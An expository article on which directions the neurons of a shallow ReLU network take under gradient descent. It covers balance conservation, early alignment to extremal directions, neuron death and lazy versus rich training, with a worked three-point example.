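# Which directions the neurons of a small ReLU network take when gradient descent trains it to zero loss

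## The network, the data and the question

A neural network with one hidden layer takes a list of numbers, passes it through a row of units and adds up their outputs. The most common unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent trains the network by starting from random weights, measuring the error on a set of examples (the loss), and repeatedly moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

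A network with more weights than examples can usually fit the examples exactly in infinitely many ways. All of these fits have the same loss, so the algorithm and its starting point must determine which one training reaches. Researchers call the resulting preference the implicit bias of gradient descent. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, much of this bias lies in the directions of the units' weight vectors, because a unit's direction determines which inputs activate it. The theory is close to complete for linear models but incomplete for ReLU networks, where most of the exact theorems require special data or only one or two units.

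### The network and its losses

Each hidden unit, or neuron, has a weight vector w_j as long as the input x. It computes the inner product w_j·x, keeps the result if it is positive, and multiplies it by an output weight a_j. The network adds these up:

h(x) = a_1 max(0, w_1·x) + a_2 max(0, w_2·x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x)

The number of neurons m is the width. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) uses this model, which has no bias terms, so every neuron switches on or off along a line (in higher dimensions, a hyperplane) through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input removes this restriction. For example, a one-dimensional input x becomes (x, 1), and a neuron with weights (1, −1) then returns max(0, x − 1), which switches on at 1 instead of 0. If training favours short weight vectors, it then also favours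 small biases, because the bias is an entry of the weight vector.

Multiplying w_j by a positive number and dividing a_j by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Neurons therefore differ mostly in their direction, the unit vector u_j = w_j/|w_j|.

For examples x_1, …, x_n with labels y_1, …, y_n, the squared loss is

L = (1/2n) Σ_k (h(x_k) − y_k)²

and it equals zero exactly when the network returns every label. Finite weights can achieve this, and the name for it is interpolation. When the labels are +1 and −1 and only the sign of the output matters, the usual choices are the logistic loss, which averages log(1 + exp(−y_k h(x_k))) over the examples, and the exponential loss, which averages exp(−y_k h(x_k)). Neither is ever zero. If the network has all the signs right, though, doubling all its weights quadruples its outputs and shrinks the loss, and one can keep doing this forever.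 "Trained to zero loss" means something different here: the loss tends to zero while the weights grow without limit. The weights never settle, but their directions can.

### What moves a neuron

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights θ follow a smooth path given by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Most of the theory uses it because smooth paths are easier to analyse.

Suppose neuron j is active on x_k, meaning w_j·x_k > 0. Then a small change in w_j changes the output at x_k in proportion to a_j x_k. If the neuron is inactive on x_k, a small change in w_j does nothing there. The chain rule then gives

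dw_j/dt = a_j D_j and da_j/dt = w_j·D_j, where D_j = (1/n) Σ g_k x_k

and the sum runs only over the examples on which neuron j is active. The coefficient g_k measures how much the output at x_k still needs to change. It is y_k − h(x_k) for the squared loss, y_k exp(−y_k h(x_k)) for the exponential loss, and y_k/(1 + exp(y_k h(x_k))) for the logistic loss.

A neuron's gradient is thus a weighted sum of the examples that switch it on, and nothing else enters. The list of those examples is its activation pattern. Two neurons with the same pattern have the same D, whatever their directions. A neuron active on no example is dead: its D is zero, so it never moves again. (On the boundary w_j·x_k = 0 the ReLU has no derivative. Boursier and colleagues take it to be zero there, and show that in their setting no other choice guarantees a solution for all time.)

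Activation patterns also let us define precisely when a neuron separates the classes. A separating direction has a positive inner product with every example of one label and a non-positive inner product with all the others, so a neuron pointing that way is active on every example of one class and inactive on the other class.

### Why a balanced start stays balanced

The two equations above imply that a_j² and |w_j|² both change at the rate 2a_j(w_j·D_j), so a_j² − |w_j|² stays constant during gradient flow. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved more generally that at every neuron of a ReLU network of any depth, under any differentiable loss, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant.

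In a balanced initialisation |a_j| = |w_j| for every neuron, and the conservation law preserves this equality during training. The size of a_j can therefore shrink at a relative rate of at most |D_j|, so a_j can't reach zero in finite time or change sign. Each neuron can only add to the output or only subtract from it, depending on the initial sign of a_j.

Ordinary random starting weights are not balanced. If they have size λ, the imbalance is of order λ² and stays that size, so it is negligible once the weights have grown to order one. Real training also takes finite steps, so it conserves a_j² − |w_j|² only approximately. One step of size η changes this quantity by η²((w_j·D_j)² − a_j²|D_j|²). There don't seem to be any further conservation laws of this kind. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) looked for every quantity that gradient flow conserves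 whatever the data, and found no others independent of these for the shallow ReLU architectures they checked.

Balance simplifies the motion a good deal. Write s_j for the sign of a_j and put a_j = s_j|w_j| into the equation for w_j. The motion splits into a turning part and a growing part:

du_j/dt = s_j (D_j − (u_j·D_j) u_j) and d log|w_j|/dt = s_j u_j·D_j

The first equation doesn't contain the neuron's length, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one with the same direction, pattern and sign. This makes possible an early alignment phase, in which neurons turn while the loss hardly changes. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, makes the same split for a linear model with a single weight vector and no output weight. There, however, the turning speed is divided by the vector's length, so the vector turns more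 slowly as it grows.

### Two yardsticks from linear models

Without the ReLU and the output weights, the network reduces to the linear model w·x. The endpoint of gradient flow on this model can be computed exactly for both kinds of loss.

With a linear model, the squared loss and fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors w fit every label. Gradient flow always moves w along a combination of the examples, so if it starts at zero, w stays in their span. Only one zero-loss vector lies in that span. Any other equals that vector plus some z perpendicular to all the examples, which adds |z|² to the squared length. The flow therefore ends at the shortest zero-loss vector, called the minimum-norm interpolator. Zhao (2026) gives this proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*, assuming that the flow reaches zero loss. That assumption holds for linear least squares because the errors decay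 exponentially. If the flow starts elsewhere, it ends at the zero-loss vector nearest to its start, as Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

This result depends on the coordinates used for training. In Zhao's example, a single input (1, 2) has label 1, and the shortest weight vector that fits it is (1/5, 2/5). If we write each weight as a square, w_i = v_i², and run gradient flow on v from a tiny positive start, the loss is still the same function of w, but the flow ends near (0, 1/2), the nonnegative fit whose entries have the smallest sum. A ReLU neuron multiplied by a trainable output weight is also a product of trained quantities, so there is no reason to expect the linear result to carry over unchanged.

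The second yardstick concerns the logistic and exponential losses. The data must be linearly separable, meaning that some w has y_k w·x_k > 0 for every example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough step then behaves like

w(t) = ŵ log t + (a much smaller remainder)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y_k w·x_k at least 1 for every example. Its direction is the max-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the dividing hyperplane and the nearest example. The mechanism is in the coefficients g_k. They fall off exponentially with y_k w·x_k, so as w grows, the examples nearest the boundary (the support vectors) come to supply almost the whole gradient. In the limit w is a non-negative combination of support vectors, and that is the condition characterising ŵ. The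 starting point drops out entirely, unlike in least squares.

The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the max-margin direction falls much more slowly, like 1/log t. Bao shows that rough alignment comes much sooner. For examples of length at most 1 separated with margin γ, the guarantee covers cosines with the max-margin direction only up to about √γ, so the guaranteed alignment is weak when γ is small.

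Both yardsticks are also specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales the step separately for each weight. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) found in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that Adam can first come close to maximising a margin that measures the size of w by its largest entry, and approach the maximum of the usual Euclidean margin only much later.

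### Three points in the plane

As an example, let x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (2, 2) have label +1, and let x3 = (−1, −1) have label −1. The network has no bias terms.

Since x3 points exactly away from x2, no neuron is active on both. Measure a neuron's angle anticlockwise from the horizontal axis. Between −45° and 90° it is active on x1 and x2, between 90° and 135° on x2 alone, between 135° and 270° on x3 alone, and between 270° and 315° on x1 and x3. The only dead direction is (−1, 1). So the directions that separate the positive class from the negative one fill an arc of 135 degrees, more than a third of the circle. Here are three of them:

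| Direction | Angle | Product with x1 | Product with x2 | Product with x3 | Smaller positive-class product, at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 33.7° | 3 | 10 | −5 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.00 |
| (2, −1) | −26.6° | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.89 |

All three directions have the right signs, and the outer two are 60 degrees apart. The difference matters for new inputs. For example, the input (0, 1) switches on a neuron pointing along (3, 2) but not one pointing along (2, −1).

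The three directions come from training a separating neuron with its output weight frozen at 1. Such a neuron is a linear model trained on x1 and x2, as long as its activation pattern doesn't change. Starting from zero, the linear model first moves along x1 + x2 = (3, 2) under either loss. Under the squared loss it ends where w·x1 and w·x2 both equal 1, at w = (1, −1/2), which points along (2, −1). Under the logistic loss it ends in the direction of the shortest w for which both products are at least 1, which is (1, 0). So even this simplified neuron changes direction during training, and its final direction depends on the loss.

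With the logistic loss, the linear model's direction converges slowly on all three points. The max-margin direction is again (1, 0), and both x1 and x3 are support vectors, but x3 has coefficient zero because x1 alone gives ŵ. Soudry and colleagues call such data degenerate, and their bound on the distance weakens to log log t/log t. A hand calculation with the exponential loss also gives this rate, because the first entry of w grows like log t and the second like log log t. At t = 1,000,000, w is still about 11 degrees from its limiting direction, and at t = 10^100 it is more than one degree away. With the squared loss, the linear model can't fit all three points, because its output on x3 is always minus half its output on x2.

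A ReLU network can fit them with two neurons. One has a = 1 and w = (1, −1/2) and returns 1 on both positive points and 0 on x3. The other has a = −1 and w = (−1/2, −1/2) and returns −1 on x3 and 0 on the positive points. The loss is still zero if we replace the first neuron with two neurons that have a = 1 and weights (1, −1) and (0, 1/2). Each of these fits one positive point and is inactive on the other, so neither is separating. After we rescale each neuron to be balanced, the sum of squared weights is 3.65 for the first network and 5.24 for the second. If gradient descent favored solutions with small norm here, as it does in linear regression, it would converge to the first network rather than the second.

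Whether gradient descent finds the shortest zero-loss solution is much harder to settle for a ReLU network than for a linear one. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of one and two neurons on high-dimensional data. It describes the shortest zero-loss solution as the shortest linear fit to a subset of the examples, and that subset depends on the data. During training, the examples that act on a neuron are those in its activation pattern, which can change as the neuron turns. Meanwhile the output weight grows, and the other neurons reduce the errors that were driving the turn. A neuron's final direction depends on the order of these changes.

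## How neurons turn before the loss falls

When the starting weights are small, the network's outputs are at first too small to change the errors, so each neuron turns independently of the others. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) described this early alignment phase for general data.

### The motion near zero

Suppose every starting weight has size about λ and the start is balanced, so |a_j| = |w_j|. A neuron then adds at most |w_j|²|x| to the output, and with a fixed number of neurons the output is of order λ². The coefficients g_k, which measure how much each output still has to change, keep the values they have at h = 0. These are y_k for the squared and exponential losses and y_k/2 for the logistic loss. A neuron pointing along u therefore has

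D(u) = (c/n) Σ y_k x_k, summed over the examples with u·x_k > 0

with c = 1 or c = 1/2. This vector depends only on the data and on the neuron's activation pattern. With labels ±1, the choice among the three losses changes the speed of this phase and nothing else.

Now define a function on the unit sphere:

G(u) = u·D(u) = (c/n) Σ_k y_k max(0, u·x_k)

Within one activation pattern D is constant, so G is linear there. G is also continuous, because an example contributes zero at the moment it switches on or off. Its steepest uphill direction on the sphere is D − (u·D)u, which is the expression that already appeared in the turning equation. So, with s_j the sign of the output weight,

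du_j/dt = s_j × (gradient of G on the sphere) and d log|w_j|/dt = s_j G(u_j)

A neuron with a positive output weight turns in the direction that increases G, and one with a negative output weight turns in the direction that decreases it. By the second equation, a positive-output neuron grows at the rate G(u), so it shrinks while G(u) is negative and grows faster as G(u) increases.

While a neuron's activation pattern stays fixed, we can solve its motion exactly. Let φ be the angle between the neuron's weight vector w and its target, which is D for a positive output weight and −D for a negative one. Then dφ/dt = −|D| sin φ, so tan(φ/2) shrinks by the factor exp(−|D|t) over time t. The weight vector moves only along D, so its component perpendicular to D, which has length |w| sin φ, stays constant.

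The equation for φ does not contain the starting size λ, but a neuron takes a time of about log(1/λ)/|D| to grow from size λ to size 1. For small enough λ, the neurons therefore finish turning before the loss moves. Making the starting weights ten times smaller extends the plateau by only 2.3/|D|, and much of the later theory is about whether the plateau lasts long enough for this to happen.

### Where the turning stops

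Inside a pattern, a neuron stops turning when it is parallel to D. A positive-output neuron can settle in a pattern only if the D computed from that pattern lies in it, and a negative-output neuron only if −D does. Maennel and colleagues call a vector extremal if its direction is a strict local maximum or minimum of G on the sphere. Since G is linear on each pattern, a pattern contains at most one extremal direction, and many contain none because both D and −D lie outside them.

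A neuron can also come to rest on the boundary between two patterns. Consider a positive-output neuron at the boundary w·x_k = 0. If y_k is positive, switching x_k on adds a push towards x_k, so the pushes on the two sides can't both point towards the boundary, and the neuron crosses it or moves away. If y_k is negative, switching x_k on adds a push away from x_k, and the pushes on the two sides may both point towards the boundary. In that case, gradient descent with finite steps zigzags across the boundary. In the limit of small steps, the neuron slides along it, driven by the part of D parallel to it. So a positive-output neuron can end with an inner product of exactly zero with a negative example, which still counts as separating.

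### The three points

We again use x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (2, 2) with label +1, and x3 = (−1, −1) with label −1. We find the extremal directions by computing D for every activation pattern and checking whether D or −D falls inside that pattern. The table uses the squared or exponential loss and lists 3D to avoid fractions.

| Neuron angle | Active on | 3D | Angle of D | Angle of −D | Extremal direction |
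|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° to 90° | x1, x2 | (3, 2) | 33.7° | 213.7° | D, a maximum of G |
| 90° to 135° | x2 | (2, 2) | 45° | 225° | none |
| 135° to 270° | x3 | (1, 1) | 45° | 225° | −D, a minimum of G |
| 270° to 315° | x1, x3 | (2, 1) | 26.6° | 206.6° | none |

No peak or valley of G lies on a boundary. Going anticlockwise, 3G is −1.41 at 225°, −1 at 270°, 0.71 at 315°, 3.61 at 33.7°, 2 at 90° and 0 at 135°, then returns to −1.41 at 225°. G rises steadily from its only valley, at 225°, to its only peak, at 33.7°, and then falls steadily back. So positive-output neurons turn to the peak, (3, 2)/√13, and negative-output neurons turn to the valley, (−1, −1)/√2. Both directions separate the labels, as the earlier table shows for (3, 2) and as the products of (−1, −1) with the three points, −1, −4 and 2, show for the other.

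A positive-output neuron that starts at 250° is at first active only on x3. It passes through two more activation patterns and comes within one degree of its target at about t = 6.2. On the way, it shrinks to about half its starting length and then grows to about 32 times that length. By then, a neuron that started at the target has grown about 1,700-fold. With λ = 0.001, this faster neuron has already reached a length of order one, so the loss starts falling before the slower neuron has finished turning. With λ = 0.000001, the faster neuron's length is still only about 0.002.

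The two groups also grow at different rates, |D| = 1.20 for the positive-output neurons and 0.47 for the negative-output neurons. When the positive-output neurons reach size 1, the negative-output neurons are still at about λ^0.61, which tends to zero with λ. With the squared loss and a very small λ, the loss should therefore fall in two steps, first from 1/2 to about 1/6 as the network fits x1 and x2, and later to zero as it fits x3.

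A positive-output neuron that starts between 135° and 225° is active on x3 alone and moves straight towards the ray in the dead direction (−1, 1), at 135°. Under exact gradient flow, with the ReLU's derivative at zero set to zero, the neuron stops on the ray because its gradient vanishes there. Gradient descent takes finite steps, so the neuron almost surely jumps over the ray, becomes active on x2 and continues to (3, 2). Negative-output neurons that start between 33.7° and 135° reach the ray from the other side.

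The ray has no width only because x3 points exactly opposite to x2. If we move x3 to (−1, −1.1), the ray widens into a dead arc of 2.7°. Small steps no longer jump over it, and the quarter of positive-output neurons that start between 137.7° and 227.7° die. If we move x3 to (−1, −0.9) instead, there is no dead arc and all the positive-output neurons reach their target.

### Finitely many directions, finitely many functions

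Maennel and colleagues used the fact that there are finitely many extremal directions to describe the function a trained network computes. For each set of activation patterns that have extremal directions, they consider a small network with one neuron along each of these directions, starting from vanishingly small weights and trained by gradient flow. Each set gives one function, and the data alone determine the list of possible functions. Their first theorem is that when a network of any width starts from almost any weights multiplied by λ and is trained by gradient flow, the function it computes after training converges to one on the list as λ goes to zero.

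The list is finite because there are finitely many sign patterns. Recording the sign of w·x_k as −1, 0 or +1 for each of n examples gives at most 3^n patterns, and in d dimensions the number grows no faster than a constant times n^d. The three points in the plane have eight patterns (four arcs and four rays) instead of 27, and only two of them contain an extremal direction. When n inputs lie on a line, the functions on the list are piecewise linear with at most 2n + 1 kinks.

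The second theorem shows that a greedy procedure can produce every function on the list, using no more neurons than the small network that defines that function. The procedure starts with no neurons. It then repeatedly computes G from the current errors, adds one tiny neuron along an extremal direction, and trains to convergence. This works because the groups grow at different rates, as they did on the three points. As λ shrinks, the groups become relevant one at a time, in order of decreasing |D|, and the network has time to settle in between.

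Growing a network one neuron at a time can give functions that training from infinitesimal initial weights never reaches, because the procedure may place a new neuron in an activation pattern that early alignment leaves without neurons. Maennel and colleagues counted this in favour of the growing procedure as a model of practice, since realistic initial weights leave some neurons in every pattern. They tested the procedure by training a network greedily on subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its test accuracy was close to that of ordinary gradient descent when there were many training examples, but there was a clear gap when there were few.

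The proofs are also less complete than the statements. Maennel and colleagues bound the time a neuron takes to turn. While a neuron is more than an angle δ away from its D, s·G rises at a rate of at least (D_min sin δ)², where D_min is the smallest nonzero |D|. Since G has a limited range, the neuron can't stay that far away for long, and it can change pattern only finitely often. But the bound is proportional to the number of patterns, and they didn't use it to find a value of λ that is small enough. They call their argument for the last steps, from alignment to the trained function, a "physicist's proof".

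### How small the start must be

Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) pointed out in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that the approximation h ≈ 0 holds only for a time of order log(1/λ), so this argument doesn't show that alignment finishes unless it does so within that time. They proved that it does for data in which any two examples with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. This assumption is equivalent to μ > 0, where μ is the smallest cosine between y_i x_i and y_k x_k. The three points satisfy it with μ = 0.71.

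Under this assumption, every y_i x_i has a positive inner product with D whenever a neuron is active on at least one example. So a positive-output neuron at the boundary of a positive example moves to the active side, and at the boundary of a negative example it moves to the inactive side. It never becomes inactive on a positive example or active on a negative one, so its activation pattern changes at most n times. A neuron active on n_a examples makes its next change within a time of order 1/(n_a √μ), and summing these times bounds the total time.

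Their theorem covers gradient flow from a balanced start under the logistic or exponential loss, summed over the examples. Within a time of order log n/√μ, each positive-output neuron is either active on exactly the positive examples or dead, and each negative-output neuron is either active on exactly the negative examples or dead. With an averaged loss, this takes n times longer. The neurons keep these patterns for the rest of training. If each class has at least one live neuron, the loss then falls to zero at least as fast as a constant divided by the training time t.

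The starting scale must be below a constant times exp(−(n/√μ) log n)/√m. If we set the hidden constants to 1, then 100 examples with μ = 1/4 call for weights of about 10^−400 before the division by √m, smaller than any positive number a computer can store in double precision. The bound is almost certainly much stricter than necessary. Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, starting from unbalanced random weights of size 10^−6. They first subtracted the average image, because raw pixel values are never negative and so two raw images can't have a negative inner product. The neurons aligned with the sums of the two classes after about 2,000 steps, and the weights started to grow and the loss started to fall after about 3,000. The alignment then got somewhat worse, which they attribute to digits that don't quite satisfy the assumption.

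They also found that the two phases disappear if one trains only the hidden weights. This fits the equations because, with a fixed output weight, a neuron's length grows in proportion to time instead of exponentially, so there is no long plateau. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) extends the plateau estimate to several classes, showing that the weights stay small at least until time log(1/(√m λ))/(4nX), where X bounds the length of the inputs.

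Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, dropped the requirement that the classes be well separated. Their alignment theorem covers regression as well as classification, and it needs the following assumptions:

- The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 1-Lipschitz, and at output zero it doesn't vanish for any nonzero label.
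- The examples come from a continuous probability distribution, which rules out exact coincidences such as two parallel inputs.
- The starting weights have size λ/√m, and each output weight is at least as large as the length of its input weight vector.
- G has no saddle points, meaning critical points that are neither maxima nor minima.

Let D_max be the largest |D| over all patterns, and fix any ε below 1/3. If λ is below a threshold that depends on the data, then at time τ = ε log(1/λ)/D_max the network's outputs are at most of order λ^(2−4ε). By then each neuron is either dead or aligned with an extremal direction, which is a maximum of G if its output weight is positive and a minimum if it is negative. u·D falls short of its largest possible value, |D|, by at most order λ^(ε|D|/D_max). With ε = 1/4, the outputs are at most of order λ, and the shortfall is at most of order λ^(1/4) for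 neurons with |D| = D_max.

The theorem leaves out neurons that start almost exactly opposite to their target. They turn arbitrarily slowly at first because sin φ is close to zero, and a very wide network always has a few of them. The theorem also requires each neuron that reaches zero to stay there, which a balanced start guarantees. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the condition on saddle points holds for all two-dimensional inputs, and they report that it held on every dataset for which others had analyzed training from start to finish. For data with saddle points, they prove a version with a stronger condition on the neurons.

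The theorem's threshold on λ doesn't depend on the width m, so the result still holds in the limit of infinitely many neurons. For general data, it is unknown how the threshold depends on the number of examples or the dimension. The theorem doesn't cover the three points, because x2 and x3 are parallel. Such coincidences matter, since one of the two small shifts of x3 above kills a quarter of the positive-output neurons and the other kills none.

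Both of these theorems use gradient flow. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a similar two-phase result for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from randomly drawn examples. The inputs are Gaussian, and a fixed "teacher" function produces the labels. Each neuron turns to one of two nearly opposite directions, chosen by a sign, and stays close to it while the network grows to fit the teacher. In other cases, directions must change during growth. On the three points with the squared loss, if all positive-output neurons remain active on both x1 and x2, their combined direction must still turn from (3, 2) to (2, −1) before the loss can reach zero.

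### Extremal directions that do not separate

Early alignment maximises or minimises G, and nothing in the definition of G requires the result to separate the labels. Suppose the labels are ±1 and a positive-output neuron has settled along D inside a pattern. It is active on a negative example x_i exactly when D·x_i > 0, which means

Σ y_k x_k·x_i > |x_i|², summed over the other active examples

So the other examples must push the neuron towards x_i harder than x_i pushes it away. For example, give (3, 0) the label +1 and (1, 1) the label −1. When a neuron is active on both points, 2D = (2, −1), whose inner products with them are 6 and 1. Positive-output neurons that don't die therefore turn to the direction (2, −1) and stay active on the negative example, even though a neuron in the direction (1, −2) would be active only on the positive one. This can't happen under the assumption of Min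 and colleagues, because every term on the left-hand side is then negative or zero.

The effect is most extreme when all labels are positive, as they can be in regression. Suppose also that all inputs have positive inner products with one another. Then D has a positive inner product with every input, whichever examples are active, so D lies in its own activation region only when every example is active. The single extremal direction is Σ y_k x_k, and every live positive-output neuron turns to it, whatever the individual labels are. Negative-output neurons shrink because there are no negative labels to fit. After alignment, the network behaves like a single neuron that is linear on the data. Boursier and Flammarion use three data points of this kind to construct an example where training never reaches zero loss.

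Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that if the inputs lie inside the unit ball and have a constant 1 appended, all their inner products are positive, and one neuron is generally not enough to fit positive labels. Their first theorem is consistent with this, since it describes which function training reaches but doesn't guarantee that the function fits the data.

Most datasets that researchers have analysed completely have one or two extremal directions. The exception is XOR-type data, which has four. Boursier and Flammarion say that understanding this number in general is an open problem.

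### How a neuron dies

A positive-output neuron may die if it starts out active only on negative examples. Each of these examples pushes the neuron away, and the neuron becomes inactive on them one after another. If it becomes active on a positive example before it becomes inactive on the last negative one, it can survive. Otherwise it dies and keeps its tiny weights for the rest of training.

On well-separated data, a neuron with a positive output weight can't die if it starts active on at least one positive example, because it stays active on that example. A random direction meets this condition with probability at least 1/2. So if k neurons have positive output weights, the probability that at least one ends up active on the whole positive class is at least 1 − 2^−k, which is more than 99.9 percent for ten neurons. A neuron can also die only if some direction has no positive inner product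 with any input. If the inputs surround the origin, no such direction exists and no neuron dies.

### Deeper networks

The clean separation between turning and growing depends on the fact that multiplying all weights of a network with one hidden layer by c multiplies its output by c². With L layers of weights and no biases, the factor is c^L, and near zero the direction of the whole weight vector θ turns at a speed proportional to |θ|^(L−2). This speed doesn't depend on |θ| when L = 2, but when L = 3, weights a thousand times smaller turn a thousand times more slowly.

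*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) identifies the same exponent for single neurons in two-layer networks. If scaling a neuron's weights by c scales its output by c^κ, the alignment time becomes negligible compared with the length of the plateau, as the initial weights shrink to zero, only when κ = 2. For larger κ, turning and growth slow down together, and alignment takes up a fixed share of the plateau.

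*Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) proves an alignment theorem for L > 2. It replaces G with Σ y_k h(x_k; θ) on the unit sphere of all the network's weights together. After a time of order 1/λ^(L−2), the weights are still small, and θ either points approximately along a KKT point of this function (a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum on the sphere) or has shrunk to almost nothing even relative to its starting size. The proof requires gradients that change smoothly, so it covers deep linear networks and the squared ReLU max(0, x)² but not the ordinary ReLU.

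For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the directions along which gradient flow can leave the neighbourhood of zero. In the fastest of these, the weight matrices far from the input are close to rank one, so the neurons of such a layer point almost along a single line. The part of layer ℓ that deviates from rank one, measured by squared singular values, is at most of order 1/√ℓ. Layers near the input can have higher rank, and Bantzis, Simon and Jacot give a small dataset for which the fastest direction has a first layer of rank two. They don't prove that training from a random start takes the fastest direction. They conjecture that training then passes through a series of plateaus with gradually increasing rank. The survey by Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, still describes the extension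 of early alignment beyond two layers as "widely open".

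## How the size of the starting weights changes the outcome

Early alignment requires small starting weights. With larger ones, the neurons have less time to turn before the loss falls, and once the weights are large enough, the network fits the data while its neurons still point in nearly their original directions.

### Two clocks

Take m neurons from a balanced start in which every weight vector has length about λ. Since tan(φ/2) shrinks by the factor exp(−|D|t) whatever λ is, a neuron that starts at an angle φ_0 from its target comes within a smaller angle φ after

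T_turn = (1/|D|) log(tan(φ_0/2) / tan(φ/2))

The squared lengths of the weight vectors initially add up to mλ², and the loss starts to fall when this sum gets close to the value S that the fit requires. (For the two-neuron fit of the three points, S is about 1.8.) Aligned neurons grow at the rate |D|, so this takes about

T_grow = (1/|D|) log(√S / (λ√m))

Setting the two times equal shows how far a neuron can turn while the loss is flat. If the neuron starts at 90° from its target, its remaining angle φ satisfies tan(φ/2) ≈ λ√m/√S by the time the loss falls. The neuron is then 0.1° from its target if λ√m/√S is 0.001, 11° if it is 0.1, and 53° if it is 0.5. The last figure is rough, because the estimate treats D as constant and D changes as soon as the errors do.

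Whether a start is small depends on mλ², where m is the number of neurons and λ is the length of each starting weight vector. Weight vectors of length 0.1 give mλ² = 0.1 in a network of 10 neurons and 100 in a network of 10,000. Boursier and Flammarion divide the starting weights by √m so that widening the network doesn't take it out of the small-start regime.

The proofs assume much smaller starting weights than experiments seem to need. For orthogonal inputs, Boursier and colleagues require λ to be below roughly exp(−cn)/√m for some constant c, where n is the number of examples. They also trained 200 neurons on 75 random points in 150 dimensions, starting from weights of order 10^−20/√(md), where d is the input dimension. They needed weights that small only to see the phases of training clearly separated, and much larger starting weights led to similar final states.

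### The lazy regime

For large starts, consider the errors g_i = y_i − h(x_i) under the squared loss. The chain rule gives

dg_i/dt = −(1/n) Σ_k K_ik g_k, with K_ik = Σ_j [a_j² x_i·x_k + (w_j·x_i)(w_j·x_k)]

where j runs over the neurons active on both x_i and x_k. The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entries add up m terms of size λ², so the errors decay at a rate proportional to mλ². Meanwhile a neuron turns at a speed of at most |D|, which is proportional to the errors. Over the whole of training it therefore turns by an angle of at most a constant times the initial errors divided by mλ².

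If the network's output starts at zero, the initial errors equal the labels, and the neurons turn less when the starting weights are larger. (Giving every neuron a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight makes the output start at zero.) When the starting weights are large, K hardly changes, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime. In the rich or feature-learning regime, the neurons' directions adapt to the data.

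When many neurons are spread evenly around the circle and paired in this way, training on the three points turns no neuron by more than about 2.2/(mλ²) radians, which is 1.2° when mλ² = 100. The positive-output neuron at 250° turns to 33.7° when the starting weights are tiny, but here it stays close to 250°. The network fits the labels by adding up small changes in many neurons.

Boursier and colleagues trained 60 neurons on five points on a line, starting from either small or large weights. With small weights (λ = 10^−4/√m), the neurons gathered into groups, and the final function had few kinks. With large weights (λ = 10/√m), the weights hardly moved, and the final function was close to the one predicted by the kernel at the start. Training from large weights reached zero loss much faster because it never stalled on a plateau.

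The two regimes are the ends of a spectrum. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, measure a network's position on it as one minus the cosine between K at the start of training and K at the end, so a lazy network scores near zero. The position depends on the scale of the network's output as well as the size of its weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that multiplying a finite network's output by a large constant pushes it towards the lazy end, while a small constant pushes it towards the rich end.

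### One dataset at several scales

Maennel and colleagues showed how the scale of the starting weights affects the fitted function. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with the labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. They drew one set of random starting weights and multiplied it by λ = 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and values of 0.1 and below, so the runs differed only in scale.

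At λ = 0.1 and below, the function looks like a W made of straight pieces, each joining two neighbouring points. At large λ, it curves between the points in a seemingly arbitrary way. The difference comes from the kinks. Each neuron has one, at the input where it switches on. With small starting weights, the kinks move together while the loss is still flat, and the trained network has only a few. With large starting weights, up to 200 kinks stay scattered along the line, and together they look like a curve.

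A similar contrast appeared in two dimensions, when a network was trained to fit the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of a square. Small starting weights led to a function that two neurons could compute, and larger ones led to a more complicated function.

Maennel and colleagues also suggested modelling a network with starting weights of ordinary size as an average of several of the minimal networks that tiny starting weights produce. In their experiments, such an average generalised about as well as a normally initialised network and better than a single minimal network. They presented this as a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

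### Squared loss: the start decides where training ends

With the squared loss, the gradient is zero at every zero-loss solution, so training stops at the first one it reaches. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* gives an example in which the labels are a linear function of the input. A ReLU network with four or more neurons can fit these labels exactly in infinitely many ways in which the neurons don't point along the target direction. Stochastic gradient descent that starts at one of these fits stays there.

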